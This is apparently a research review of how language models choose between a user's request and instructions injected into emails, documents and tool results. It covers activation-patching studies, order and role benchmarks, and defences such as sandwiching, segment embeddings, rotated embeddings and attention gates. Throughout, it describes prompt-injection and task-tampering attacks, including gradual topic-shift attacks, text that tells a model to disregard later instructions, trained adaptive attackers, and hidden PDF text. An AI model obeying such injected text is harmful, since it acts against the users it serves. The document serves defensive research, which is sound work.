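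Each of the four directions, used alone, achieved 11–26% at a strength where the average direction achieved 40%. The direction that best separated the two outcomes across all four conflicts achieved 16%, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to which direction will change the model's behaviour. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested each conflict both ways round, and two of the eight arrangements stayed near zero even with the intervention. Their program also counted one answer as present tense when the model had switched to the future tense and stopped answering the question.

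Steering at layer 12 works well below the late layers where Wen and colleagues found the strongest effects. The methods are too different for these results to contradict each other, since steering adds a vector throughout the answer, while Wen and colleagues replace a single activation before the answer begins. The layer at which an intervention works therefore depends partly on the type of intervention.

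Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b at the last token of the system prompt, before the model had read the conflicting message. The probes predicted well at that token which instruction the model would follow, but performed close to chance (47–53%) when applied to later tokens. Because of the causal mask, the activation at the last system-prompt token cannot reflect what the user is about to ask. The probes must be relying on the system prompt itself, since models follow some instructions more reliably than others. This makes the outcome partly predictable, but it doesn't show that the model has already chosen which instruction to follow.

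### What an effect at the last token leaves open

A successful attack in these experiments rules out a strong commitment in that run, because the trusted text alone did not determine the action. Patching could show where resistance comes from in runs where the attack fails, but a late peak at the final input token is compatible with very different sources of resistance.

Suppose the choice to summarise is fixed by the end of the request and encoded in the request's activations. The lower layers have not yet copied this information to the final input token. Replacing that token's activation at layer 10 changes little, because attention in the higher layers can still copy the information from the request's activations, which were not replaced. By layer 24 the information has been copied, so replacing the final token's activation changes the action.

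Now suppose the model chooses between the request and the invoice line only at the final input token. Replacing that token's activation before the choice would do little, while replacing it afterwards would change the action. The pattern would be the same again if the model had chosen to follow the invoice line while reading it and the final token only collected the result. In each case, the peak shows when the final token's activation begins to carry the outcome, not where in the text the model determined it.

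An older paper, *Look Before You Leap* (2023), did at least test a known request in that activation. Variengien and Winsor gave models stories and questions, such as what city a story is set in, and copied the middle-layer activation at the last token from one prompt into a prompt with another story and another question. The model then tended to answer the first question about the second story. The lower layers had processed the first question without access to the second story, and the upper layers searched that story without access to the first question. Even so, the right answer kept more than 70% of its original probability in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task. The experiment covered 18 models, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, and 15 kinds of task. One kind of prompt put the question before the story, as in the email case.

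Researchers countered a simple form of prompt injection, in which distracting text made the model output an unrelated word, by copying in an activation from a single trusted prompt whose answer a person had checked. Accuracy rose from 15.5% to 97.5% on Pythia-12b and from 0% to 70.5% on the smaller Pythia-410m, with no change on harmless prompts.

A model can carry out a task fixed in a clean run even though its upper layers can still attend to the distracting text. This is the best evidence here that something like a strong commitment is possible in an ordinary transformer. However, the researchers patched in the commitment after the model had read the distraction. Without the patch, the models mostly failed, and nobody had adapted the distractions to the patch.

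### Changing the request's own activations

The swap described at the start would be a more direct test, because it replaces the activations over the trusted request, which the model computes before it reads any untrusted text. Repeating the swap with an injected line in the email would show how much those activations still influence which instruction the model follows.

The replacement activations have to come from a run with a different request. A matched pair like those of Yu and colleagues wouldn't work, because if everything before the email is identical, the request's activations are identical too, whether or not the model later obeys the email.

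*Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (Pola and Balasubramanian, 2025) comes closest to this test. It uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the key words of the instruction. In one pair, both prompts listed "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", but one asked for the value of "glyph" and the other for the value of "fruit". Pola and Balasubramanian copied the activations at the key words from one prompt to the other, one layer at a time, and checked whether the answer switched. They did this in Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

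Patching the key words in the lower layers often flipped the answer, as expected, because replacing a word's activation at the bottom of the model is almost the same as changing the word. The flip rate fell to near zero above a certain layer, which the researchers call the onset. By then, the necessary information had already moved from the key words to later tokens. Patching the last token began to flip answers only around that layer, and even at its peak it flipped fewer than patching the key words had. Some of the information may therefore have been at the tokens in between, such as those in the instruction to answer in one word.

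These prompts contained no attack, and the facts came before the instruction, so the activations over the instruction could depend on the facts. Only a few words separated the instruction from the answer, whereas in the email case a whole email would come between the request and the action.

Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, shows how swapping only the request could give a misleading result. Each prompt gave a rule, such as cancelling an order only if its status is pending, followed by a status. Li processed a prompt with one status, then replaced only the cached keys and values for that status with those for another. Across four families of models, the decision hardly changed. On Llama-3.1-8B, the swap produced none of the change seen in a fresh run with the new status, while recomputing everything after the status produced all of it.

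Li explains that the model had already worked out what the status implied and stored the conclusion at later tokens, especially punctuation and line breaks. Copying just the eight most influential of these tokens produced 74–79% of the change, while copying eight random ones produced at most 3.5%. The same pattern appeared when the status stayed fixed and one word of the rule changed, which is closer to swapping a request. Replacing that word's keys and values had no effect, but replacing those of the later tokens reversed the decision.

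If models handle the email request this way, swapping only the request's activations could leave the assistant summarising, because the activations at the email's tokens still encode the old task. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the model had not used what it computed over the request. But if the researcher also recomputes everything after the request, at every layer, the experiment is the same as an ordinary run with a different request. Researchers need both versions to separate the request's direct influence on the final token from its influence through the email.

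Storing the task at later tokens would also give the attacker a chance to change it, since those tokens belong to the email. In Li's experiments, a model that had already stored a conclusion still corrected its decision after one line was added near the end, giving the new status and stating that it overrode earlier conclusions. That line was a legitimate update, but an injected line might change the decision in the same way.

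There seems to be no published experiment that swaps the activations of a trusted request when a hostile email follows it, but the tools to do so exist. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) copies a prompt's stored keys and values between a model and a fine-tuned version of it, and checks on some tasks that the output stays coherent.

Such an experiment would also have to treat reasoning models separately. When Qwen3-8B answered Li's prompts directly, replacing only the status had no effect on the decision, but when it reasoned in writing first, the same replacement changed the decision completely. While reasoning, the model reread the status instead of relying on the stored conclusion. An assistant that reasons before acting may also reread the user's request, but it can reread the invoice line too.

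## How order, role and type of injected instruction affect behaviour

Researchers can also look for commitment by changing the text a model receives and recording which instruction it follows. These tests can rule out some accounts of how the model chooses a task, but they can't show when it settled on one. They work on commercial models whose activations outsiders can't read.

### What different accounts predict about order

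Suppose a researcher gives a model two conflicting instructions from different sources and tests them in both orders. If the model settles on the first instruction it reads, it will follow whichever comes first. If it waits until the end and favours recent text, it will follow whichever comes last. If it chooses by authority, it will follow the same source in both orders.

Strong commitment predicts that the model will follow the user's request over the email's instruction when the request comes first. It predicts nothing when the email comes first, because the model can't commit to a request it hasn't read. A model that weighs authority only at the final input token would also follow the request, so following the request doesn't show early commitment, although following the email's instruction is evidence against it. The weak and middle senses of commitment don't predict which instruction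 the model will follow.

### First within a message, often last across messages

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested the effect of order with a benchmark called WhoWins. Each of its 1,080 scenarios combines a task with incompatible instructions, such as naming the fields of a data file in two different styles. The instructions come from up to five sources: the operator who runs the assistant, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a note saved from an earlier session. Each instruction keeps the same wording while its position, its role and the message containing it change.

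A program scored 1.89 million replies from 14 open-weight models with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters. The Qwen models ran both with and without written reasoning, which made 26 configurations. The percentages below exclude replies that followed none of the competing instructions.

One experiment gave models a line from the user that conflicted with a line from the saved note, followed by the task. When both lines were in the same message as the task, models followed the first line 72–95% of the time, depending on the configuration. When each line was in its own message, they followed the first 23–63% of the time. The table shows how the model families differed on this and three related measures.

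| | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line wins, same message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| First line wins, separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| User's line beats tool result, both orders pooled | 53–73% | 60–79% | 69–77% |
| Operator's line, sent first, beats a later line | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

The two layouts in the first experiment present the same lines in the same order, so a model that chose which line to follow by order alone would favour the same one in both. Most of the Qwen configurations instead switched from favouring the first line to favouring the last when a message boundary separated them. The gpt-oss models went from a clear preference for the first line to almost none.

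A later message may look like a correction, while a later line in the same message does not. This explanation also fits a result on Qwen 3, where the later of two lines had its largest advantage when it also came after the task. It won 17–29 percentage points less often when both lines came before the task. An injected line in an email arrives in a separate message after the request, which is where recency helped most on these models.

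However, WhoWins contains ordinary conflicts between instructions, with no attacks. Its tool result comes from a configuration the agent reads and might reasonably obey, whereas a supplier's email has no authority over the assistant. So the benchmark shows that these models don't generally keep to the first instruction they read, but not how often they would follow an injected instruction over a user's request.

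Putting an instruction in the system message didn't reliably protect it either. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank the developer message, which carried the operator's line in these tests, above the user's messages. The gpt-oss models did follow the operator's line in most decided conflicts, but they often took no action. When those replies are included, the smaller model followed the operator's line only 35% of the time and the larger one 51%.

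Laddha and colleagues also sent the operator's text as a user message labelled with its source. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed the text less often when it was in the real system or developer message than when it was in the labelled user message. This drop appeared in all 26 configurations and ranged from 6 to 49 points. The nearby tool descriptions, rather than the role itself, may explain it. Chat formats also place these descriptions in the system or developer turn, and the drop did not appear in formatting tasks, which offered no task tools.

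Users would seldom have known that the model had dropped an instruction, because at most 3% of decided replies in any configuration mentioned the conflict or hedged.

### Warnings before and after the untrusted text

Developers often add a warning that the untrusted text may contain instructions. If what a model reads first affects how it treats later text, a warning before the untrusted text should work differently from the same warning after it.

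Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, tested prompt injection on language models that grade students' work. Their prompt put the student's answer, which was untrusted, after the question but before the reference answer and marking rubric, which were trusted. The attacker was a student who added text to the answer to get a higher mark. Across five models and three kinds of attack, 57% of attempts raised the mark when there was no defence.

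The researchers tested three warnings at different places in the prompt and measured Qwen3-4B's attention to the injected line. A warning just before the student's answer cut that attention by 54.5%, compared with about 28% for one just after the answer and about 32% for one after the rubric. The later warnings received about as much attention as the early one, or more, so a lack of attention to them does not alone explain their smaller effect.

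The causal mask may explain why the warning's position matters, because a warning can change the activations over the injected line only if it comes before the answer. A later warning can still change what the final input token attends to. Li, Filippov and colleagues similarly suggest that the early warning shapes how the model first interprets the answer.

The evidence for this is thin. The three warnings differed in wording as well as position, and the early one also enclosed the student's answer in markers. The attention figures come from one small model, averaged over all its layers and heads, and a line can lose attention and still determine the output. Warnings also protected the marks much better on some models than on others. Hand-written attacks on Qwen3-4B succeeded about 60% of the time without a warning and 23% with one, but on Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 100% and 95%.

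Tests on other tasks suggest that a warning usually protects a model less than repeating the request does. According to *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025), the warning normally goes between the original instruction and the untrusted text, and the repeated request goes after that text. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) compares the two defences on seven language tasks. The average attack success rate was 75% with no defence, 74% with the warning and 44% with the repeated request. An early warning may therefore do little to change what a model does, even if it changes how the model reads an injected line.

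### Repeating the task after the document

Researchers call repeating the request "sandwiching" because the untrusted text sits between two copies of the task. For agents, the version in *RAISED* (2026) adds a task reminder with the user label after every tool response, while the version in *MetaPI* (2026) restates the task before and after every tool output.

*TopicAttack* (2025) measures how well sandwiching works against attacks of different strengths. The models answered factual questions using a document that contained an injected instruction, such as one to advertise a product. A naive attack inserts only the instruction. A combined attack adds several known tricks, such as pretending that the model has finished the user's task. The paper's own attack adds a made-up conversation that moves gradually from the document's subject to the injected instruction. The table gives the attack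 success rates without a defence and with the request repeated.

| Model | Naive | Combined | Gradual change of topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 54% → 20% | 87% → 50% | 88% → 80% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 23% → 8% | 81% → 33% | 97% → 60% |
| GPT-4o | 19% → 9% | 96% → 9% | 100% → 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% → 10% | 98% → 16% | 100% → 62% |

The exact figures for the naive attack on Llama-3-8B are 53.56% and 19.67%. On GPT-4o, repeating the request cut the combined attack's success rate by more than 85 percentage points, but the gradual attack still succeeded most of the time. On GPT-4o mini, the gradual attack succeeded 99% of the time even with the request repeated.

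Part of the gradual attack's strength comes from text that counters sandwiching by telling the model to disregard later instructions. When the researchers removed this text, the attack's success rate against sandwiching on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 73% to 47% on one set of questions. The attacker did not need access to the model to prepare for sandwiching, so results from attacks that ignore the defence are weak evidence of how well it would withstand adaptive ones.

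The benefit of sandwiching, like Qin and colleagues' results with repeated tasks, fits better with a model that can still be influenced when it finishes the document than with one that has already settled on its task. Repeating the request after the document makes it the most recent instruction, and may also help by marking where the document ends.

Sandwiching keeps the original request in place, so it can't show how a request before the document compares with one after it. The closest comparison is in WhoWins, where the operator's line won more often when it was moved from before a competing line to after it, by 20–48 points on Qwen 3 and 12–20 points on gpt-oss. Attackers benefit from a late position too. In *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of long documents, injections in the middle or at the end consistently succeeded more often than those at the front. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*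 (2026), where models wrote compliance documents, injections succeeded 57% of the time inside the source document and 73% when appended to the prompt. Appending an injection also takes it out of the document, so position may not explain the whole difference.

A preference for late text helps the attacker, but the opposite preference can make a model ignore the user's new requests. *Heads of Security* (2026) gives an example from a model trained with SecAlign, a method that teaches models to ignore injected instructions. A user asked for a video title based on some text, and the model supplied one. When the user then asked about the differences between two programming languages, the model suggested titles for a video on the subject. It responded in much the same way when the user next asked about becoming an accountant. The model treated both new requests as more material for the first task.

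### Instructions that add to the task

So far the two instructions have mostly conflicted, so the assistant could follow only one. But an attacker often doesn't need the assistant to abandon its original task. In the invoice example, an injected line could replace the task, so that the assistant forwards the invoice and writes no summary. It could add to the task, so that the assistant writes the summary and also forwards the invoice. Or it could alter the task, so that the assistant writes only a summary but includes the attacker's bank details in it.

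A commitment to "summarise this email" can mean that the assistant will at least write a summary, or that it will write a summary and do nothing else. The first kind of commitment prevents an injected instruction from replacing the summary, but not from adding another task. The user can find the added task hard to notice because the summary still arrives as expected.

A 2026 study submitted to an online forum compared two kinds of instruction injected into tool results, such as weather reports. Additions told the model to include a meaningless string in its answer, and replacements told it to reply with that string alone. Additions succeeded in 88.5% of 96 attempts. Replacements succeeded in 34.4% when worded calmly and 38.5% when worded aggressively, so tone seems to have made little difference.

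These figures probably exaggerate how attached the models were to the user's task. Both replacements openly told the model to drop the original question, which is a familiar sign of an attack, so some models may have resisted because they recognised it. The study's refund test supports this. Every injected line in that test asked for the same unauthorised refund, but a calm note succeeded in 24 of 48 attempts, while a version that announced it was overriding the refund policy succeeded in only 9. The study also counted an addition as successful if the string appeared without a warning, which is an easy standard for the attacker to meet. The strings looked so artificial that one model discussed in its reasoning what it was expected to do in the test.

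Hermon and colleagues designed their benchmark to detect when a model does the user's task and also answers an injected question. The task may be to translate the text that contains the question, in which case the model should translate the question but not answer it. The benchmark scores the translation and the answer separately because a model can do both, and a test that checked only the translation would miss the attack.

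An injected instruction that adds to the task is especially hard to refuse when the user's request relies on the document for the details of the task. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave the AI assistants Claude and Codex a PDF of an algebra quiz and asked for a complete answer sheet. The printed page had five problems and an optional challenge. The file also contained invisible text, which included several instructions aimed at AI models and a sixth problem.

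Both assistants solved the visible problems correctly, and neither complied with a hidden request involving a cryptographic signature or reproduced a hidden phrase. But both solved the sixth problem, while noting that it was not on the printed page. Codex also wrote that it was treating embedded notes as document content, not instructions. Howard ran each assistant only once with the hidden text and once without it, so the result is just an illustration. It shows why committing to a request may not fix the task, since the request here was for answers to the quiz and the document determined what the quiz contained.

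Injections found on real web pages succeed much less often than those researchers design. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* tested such injections on 13 models and found a success rate of 3.9% when the models received the page as plain text. The rates were lower for other formats, partly because the models often failed to produce a usable answer. Some models warned the user about an injection and still followed it in the same run.

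### Text that alters the task

Some attacks change a task's result without replacing the task. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, attacks that falsified the output succeeded most often, and attacks that tried to override the model's instructions succeeded least often, at 48%.

In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) devote a benchmark to this problem, which they call task tampering. In one case, the user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence contains false information that would justify a refund of $1,074.99. An agent that accepts this information still resolves the dispute, as the user asked, but pays too much.

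In this benchmark, text counts as an attack if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make, even if it contains no instruction. For instance, the buyer may describe the damage but has no authority to set the refund. If the user had only asked what reason the buyer gave, a false reason would be misinformation, not an injection, because the buyer is the proper source for that answer.

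The benchmark has 90 cases set in offices, software projects and online marketplaces. Within each case, the researchers kept the harmful result the same and varied the subject of the planted text. The text either told the agent what outcome to pursue, which is closest to an ordinary injected instruction, or made a false claim about the rules, the consequences of an action, the available options, the meaning of a figure or the current situation. The table gives the average attack success rates for five models, including DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

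| What the planted text targets | No defence | Request repeated | Suspected injections removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome to pursue | 15.0% | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| The rule for deciding | 21.2% | 10.9% | 5.4% |
| The consequences of an action | 13.7% | 7.9% | 2.7% |
| The available options | 19.0% | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| The meaning of a figure | 12.4% | 7.4% | 9.5% |
| The current state of affairs | 18.6% | 15.8% | 12.1% |

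Repeating the request more than halved the success of attacks on the outcome, but it reduced the success of attacks on the current state by only about 15%. This makes sense if repetition works by reminding the agent what to do. An agent that wrongly believes the authorised refund is $1,074.99 will pay that amount however often the user tells it to follow the order record. The defence that removes suspected injections was also less effective against attacks on the current state, because a false statement about a refund looks like ordinary evidence in a dispute.

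Zhang and colleagues also had another model classify how GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to the planted text. In about 99% of the cases where these agents explicitly resisted, they cited the source that the user had put in charge. GLM-5 called the text manipulative in only 18% of those cases, and Sonnet 4.5 in 43%. So an agent can resist tampering by applying a rule from the user's request, without recognising an attack. Applying such a rule is closer to what a strong commitment would require than refusing suspicious text is, although the agent may have applied it only after reading the buyer's claim.

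To prevent tampering, an agent would have to commit to both the task and the source of each important detail, such as the amount or the recipient. Fixing its sequence of tools in advance isn't enough, because injected text can change the amount of a refund even when issuing the refund is the right step.

This is easier in the benchmark than in everyday use, because every benchmark request either fixes the disputed decision or specifies the record or procedure that settles it. A request such as "summarise this email" does neither. If the supplier's email contains new bank details, a faithful summary should mention them, but the request does not specify whether to present them as fact or as a claim that someone needs to check.

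## Separating trusted and untrusted text inside the model

An ordinary model has to infer from its input which parts came from the user. The software around it usually has this information, because it receives the user's message and fetches other text, such as emails, separately. Several research groups have changed models to use this information directly. Some mark every token with its source, some limit the attention that untrusted tokens can receive, and some pass untrusted text through a different part of the model.

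These changes add little to commitment in the weak sense, since the email can't change the activations for an earlier request. Marking tokens could strengthen commitment in the middle sense, by helping ensure that the activations still show which of two instructions is the user's. Limiting attention could strengthen commitment in the strong sense, because it reduces the email's influence on what the model does.

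### Marking every token with its source

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, argue that the signal from a chat format's few role labels is likely to fade over a long document and that attackers may copy the labels. They instead add a second learned vector, called a segment embedding, to the vector for every token:

starting vector = token vector + segment vector

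The model has separate segment vectors for system instructions, user instructions, outside data and its own output. The word "forward" therefore has a different starting vector in the request than in the email. The software assigns the segment vector, even when an attacker writes the email.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models with and without segment embeddings and attacked them with instructions to, for example, output the word "hacked". Segment embeddings improved average robustness by up to 15.75% against indirect injections and by up to 18.68% on a broader benchmark that included malicious users. However, the attacks were fixed and every conversation had one turn.

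A later paper, *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), trained models on ordinary instructions, with no attacks in the training data, and found that segment embeddings didn't consistently help them separate instructions from data. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe could distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly before the first layer, but in the higher layers its accuracy fell to about the level of a model without segment embeddings, so the signal from the segment embeddings seems to fade as the layers revise the vectors.

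*Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) addresses this by applying a role vector at every layer, with a separate table of vectors for each layer. Other papers still use segment embeddings but combine them with other methods. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, adds special boundary tokens and further training to give a Llama model five levels of authority.

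### Rotating the email's embeddings

Zverev and colleagues' method, ASIDE, rotates the starting vector of every data token by 90 degrees. It splits the vector into pairs of numbers and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). If a word's vector begins (3, 1) in the request, the same word's vector begins (−1, 3) in the email. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning to learn to use it.

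The rotation doesn't provide the guarantee that Pant and colleagues consider impossible for ordinary models, because the final input token still takes in content from the email.

Zverev and colleagues tested six base models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They measured separation by placing an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the prompt. A model scored well if it obeyed the instruction only in the first case. ASIDE raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points over a conventional model that used special boundary tokens and a prompt explaining which part was data.

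It also lowered the average attack success rate on all four sets of indirect injections, from 15% to 5% on the set where it helped most and from 45% to 36% on the set where it helped least. The benefit depended heavily on the model. On one set, the rate fell from 33% to 10% for Mistral 7B but stayed at 44% for Llama 2 7B. These attacks were also fixed in advance.

To check that the rotation was responsible, the researchers took 1,000 prompts with an injected instruction in the data and restored the ordinary instruction embeddings for the injected tokens only, leaving the words and their positions unchanged. The model then followed the injection almost twice as often.

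This is stronger causal evidence than the role probes provide, because only the source mark changed here, whereas Ye and colleagues varied the text around the command. The data mark made the model less likely to follow injections, but the model still followed some, because nothing in the architecture forces it to treat rotated text only as data.

### Gating attention

*Heads of Security* changes how much attention the two kinds of text receive. The software sorts tokens into three channels: trusted text, untrusted text and the chat format's own markers. Each attention head then learns a set of gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that scale the attention from one channel to another. If γⱼ is the gate that applies when token i attends to token j, the attention formula becomes:

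weight of i on j = γⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) / [γ₁ exp(sᵢ₁) + γ₂ exp(sᵢ₂) + … + γᵢ exp(sᵢᵢ)]

The model computes each gate as γ = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)), where g is a learned number. Multiplying by γ is the same as adding log γ to the attention score, so a gate close to 0 works almost like the causal mask.

The table continues the earlier numerical example, with a gate of 0.1 on untrusted text and a gate of 1 on the request.

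| | exp(score) | Weight without gate | exp(score) × gate | Weight with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted request | 7.39 | 0.24 | 7.39 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary data | 2.72 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Injected line | 20.09 | 0.67 | 2.01 | 0.21 |

With the same values as before (+1 for the request, −1 for the injected line and 0 for ordinary data), the head's output rises from −0.42 to 0.56, which again favours summarising.

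The gate acts at the right point if a model reassembles its task at the final input token, as the work on task representations suggests. It makes that token draw more on the request and less on the email, and it doesn't require the model to have committed to a task earlier.

But the gate reduces the attention scores of the injected line and the rest of the email by the same proportion, so the injected line still gets about seven times as much weight as the rest. With a clean email, the same gate would cut the weight on ordinary data from 0.27 to 0.04. If every head had this gate, the model would have very little of the email to summarise.

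The researchers tested this by applying one fixed gate to untrusted text in every head of GPT-OSS-20B. The table gives the results on AgentDojo, with gate values relative to trusted text, so 1 means no change.

| Gate on untrusted text | User tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in every head | 53.6% | 23.8% |
| 0.24 in every head | 60.8% | 11.1% |
| 0.09 in every head | 50.8% | 1.5% |
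| 0.04 in every head | 22.6% | below 0.4% |
| Learned separately for each head | 59.6% | 1.1% |

Learned gates stop nearly all the attacks and come close to the best task completion in the table. Most heads learned to shift attention away from untrusted text, but a minority learned to shift attention towards it.

That minority seems to help the model notice attacks. In a test where GPT-OSS-20B had to summarise emails and flag any injected instructions, the unmodified model flagged 11% of them. It flagged 28% with only the gates that favour untrusted text switched on, and 3% with all the gates on. In every version, the model sent the email that the attacker wanted less than 1% of the time. Together, the gates protected the user's task but made the user less likely to hear about the attack.

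### A comparison under adaptive attack

In October 2026, *Heads of Security* compared its gates with ASIDE and with SecAlign, a defence that changes the model only through training. SecAlign training gives the model a user's instruction, data containing an injected instruction, and two replies, and adjusts the model to favour the reply that follows the user. The gates use the same training objective and much the same data, but training changes only 18,432 gate values in GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 38 million parameters for SecAlign, and 46,080 in Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 349 million.

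In the black-box test, attackers had access only to the target's responses. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model to rewrite an attacker's goal until the target called the attacker's tool. They trained separate attackers against different targets, then tried each one on every version of the model, using 100 new goals from InjecAgent, a benchmark for tool-using agents. The table gives the attack success rates.

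| | No defence | SecAlign | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, fixed attacks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, strongest trained attacker | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, fixed attacks | 16% | 5% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, strongest trained attacker | 99% | 82% | 1% |

GPT-OSS-20B would have appeared to need no defence if it had been tested only with the fixed attacks. The two defences performed very differently against trained attackers. For comparison, an attacker trained against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded against it 36% of the time.

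The attack success rates for the gates may still be underestimates. For both models, the most successful attacker against the gates was one trained against SecAlign. The attacker trained against the gates succeeded only 3% of the time on GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers think it succeeded too rarely during training to learn much. If so, a better-trained attacker might succeed considerably more often.

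In their white-box test, the attacker had access to the model's weights and gates. GPT-5.6 Sol spent 50 rounds developing an attack aimed at the gates, and the researchers then used the best version against all three forms of GPT-OSS-20B. Against the gates, the attack needed 2.6 to 2.7 times as much computing to succeed in half the cases on AgentDojo, and 3.2 to 3.6 times as much on InjecAgent.

This delays the attack but does not block it. With its full computing budget on InjecAgent, the attack succeeded in 95% of cases against the undefended model, 100% against SecAlign and 90% against the gates. The researchers had enough compute for only 20 cases on Llama-3.3-70B. The attack succeeded in 12 of them against the undefended model, 6 against SecAlign and 7 against the gates, but 20 cases are too few to rank the two defences.

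The attention formula suggests one reason why gates don't stop a determined attacker. Raising the injected line's attention score by 2.3 cancels out a gate of 0.1, since exp(2.3) is about 10. An attacker who can optimise the text against the model may be able to find wording that raises the score that much.

### What the defences cost

The gates had little effect on ordinary questions. With five worked examples in the prompt, the undefended GPT-OSS-20B scored 68% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. It scored 67% with gates, 59% with SecAlign and 52% with ASIDE.

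SecAlign did far more damage to Llama-3.3-70B. On school mathematics problems with one worked example, accuracy fell from 94% to 2%, because the model often answered the example instead of the real question. In three-turn conversations, it followed the user's second instruction only 43% of the time when the message with that instruction also included data. The undefended and gated models almost always followed it.

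As in the earlier video-title example, the SecAlign version tended to stick to the first task it had read even after the user had moved on, yet it had little protection against trained attackers. The researchers think more varied training data might prevent these failures, since the data used contained only single-turn conversations.

The gates themselves had a real drawback on agent tasks. The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, which uses the same software as AgentDojo and covers shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks.

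| | No defence | SecAlign | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, tasks completed under attack | 36.2% | 63.9% | 52.4% |
| AgentDojo, attack success rate | 23.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDyn, tasks completed without an attack | 33.7% | 41.7% | 18.3% |
| AgentDyn, attack success rate | 18.5% | 5.4% | 1.4% |

On AgentDyn, the gated model completed about half as many tasks as the undefended one with no attacker present. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar trade-off. With the setting behind its headline result, it completed 42% of AgentDyn tasks without an attack, compared with 58% when undefended. With a milder setting, it completed 55% but let through 9% of the attacks instead of 1%.

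ASIDE almost completely failed at tool use. The GPT-OSS-20B version completed 9 of 95 AgentDojo tasks without an attack and none of the 60 on AgentDyn. In 79 of the AgentDojo tasks, it got no tool output. When a user asked it to carry out the items on an online to-do list, it wrote that it was fetching the list but didn't make the call.

The failure doesn't show that rotation is incompatible with tools, because Zverev and colleagues designed ASIDE for single-turn prompts and the researchers who developed the gates adapted it to a reasoning model. They tried eight versions, with different training data, training methods and rules about which text to rotate, and none completed more than about a tenth of the AgentDojo tasks. A defence's security figures mean little without its task completion rate, because an agent that can't call tools also scores very well on security. The adapted ASIDE had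 an attack success rate of 0% on AgentDojo.

### Blocking attention completely

A stricter design would set the gate to exactly zero, so that no trusted token could attend to the email. The model's answer would then depend only on the request, for the same reason that later text cannot affect the request's activations. This design would guarantee a strong commitment, but it could not be used to summarise an email because the model would never read it.

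An ordinary transformer uses the final input token both to determine the task and to collect the content needed to do it. Unless the model has separate parts for these two functions, a hard mask that keeps the email from influencing the choice of task also keeps the model from collecting the email's content.

The closest design that anyone seems to have built is in Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*. They call it a Provenance-Aware Transformer. It labels each token as coming from the operator, the model, the user or an untrusted source, and adds an embedding for that label. When the model's own tokens or the user's tokens attend to untrusted ones, it also adds a large negative number to the attention score:

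new score = sᵢⱼ − δ

The same penalty applies in every head and layer. A penalty of 10, for instance, would divide exp(score) by more than 10,000. Because training can adjust the penalty, it is a very strong gate but not quite a hard mask.

Attack success rates were close to zero after training. On Llama-3-8B, they fell from 17–33% across the four test sets to at most 0.7%. Two white-box attacks succeeded about half the time against the undefended model and less than 2% of the time against the trained one.

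Nearly all the protection came from the penalty. When Zhang, Huang and Gu removed it from the trained model but kept the source embeddings, attack success rates on Llama-3-8B rose to 68–90%, well above the original model's. The model had apparently not learned to resist injected instructions that it could still read, probably because the penalty had made that unnecessary.

However, the labels in the training examples were unusually helpful. The researchers inserted an instruction into a passage and labelled only that instruction as untrusted, leaving the rest as permitted content. The held-out test set from the same benchmark was built the same way. Real software could label the supplier's whole email as external, but it could not identify which line was the attack. Software that could pick out the invoice line could delete it instead of labelling it.

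If the software instead labelled the whole email as untrusted, the model would lose the news about the late delivery along with the invoice line. Zhang, Huang and Gu acknowledge that their design suppresses legitimate content in the untrusted category just as strongly. Their main test of usefulness consists of general questions, not tasks based on untrusted documents, so it doesn't measure this loss.

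### Reading untrusted text through a separate encoder

Many current models can also read images, which a separate vision encoder processes before the language model receives the result. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence called Pictionary that uses this ability. It turns each untrusted document into a picture of its text and leaves the system prompt and the user's request as ordinary text.

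The idea depends on models learning to follow instructions mostly from text, while images usually appear in training as something to describe or answer questions about. The researchers tested six models, and all of them followed a single instruction nearly every time, whether it appeared as text or as an image. When given two conflicting instructions, one in each form, the models were between 2 and 300 times as likely to follow the text as the image.

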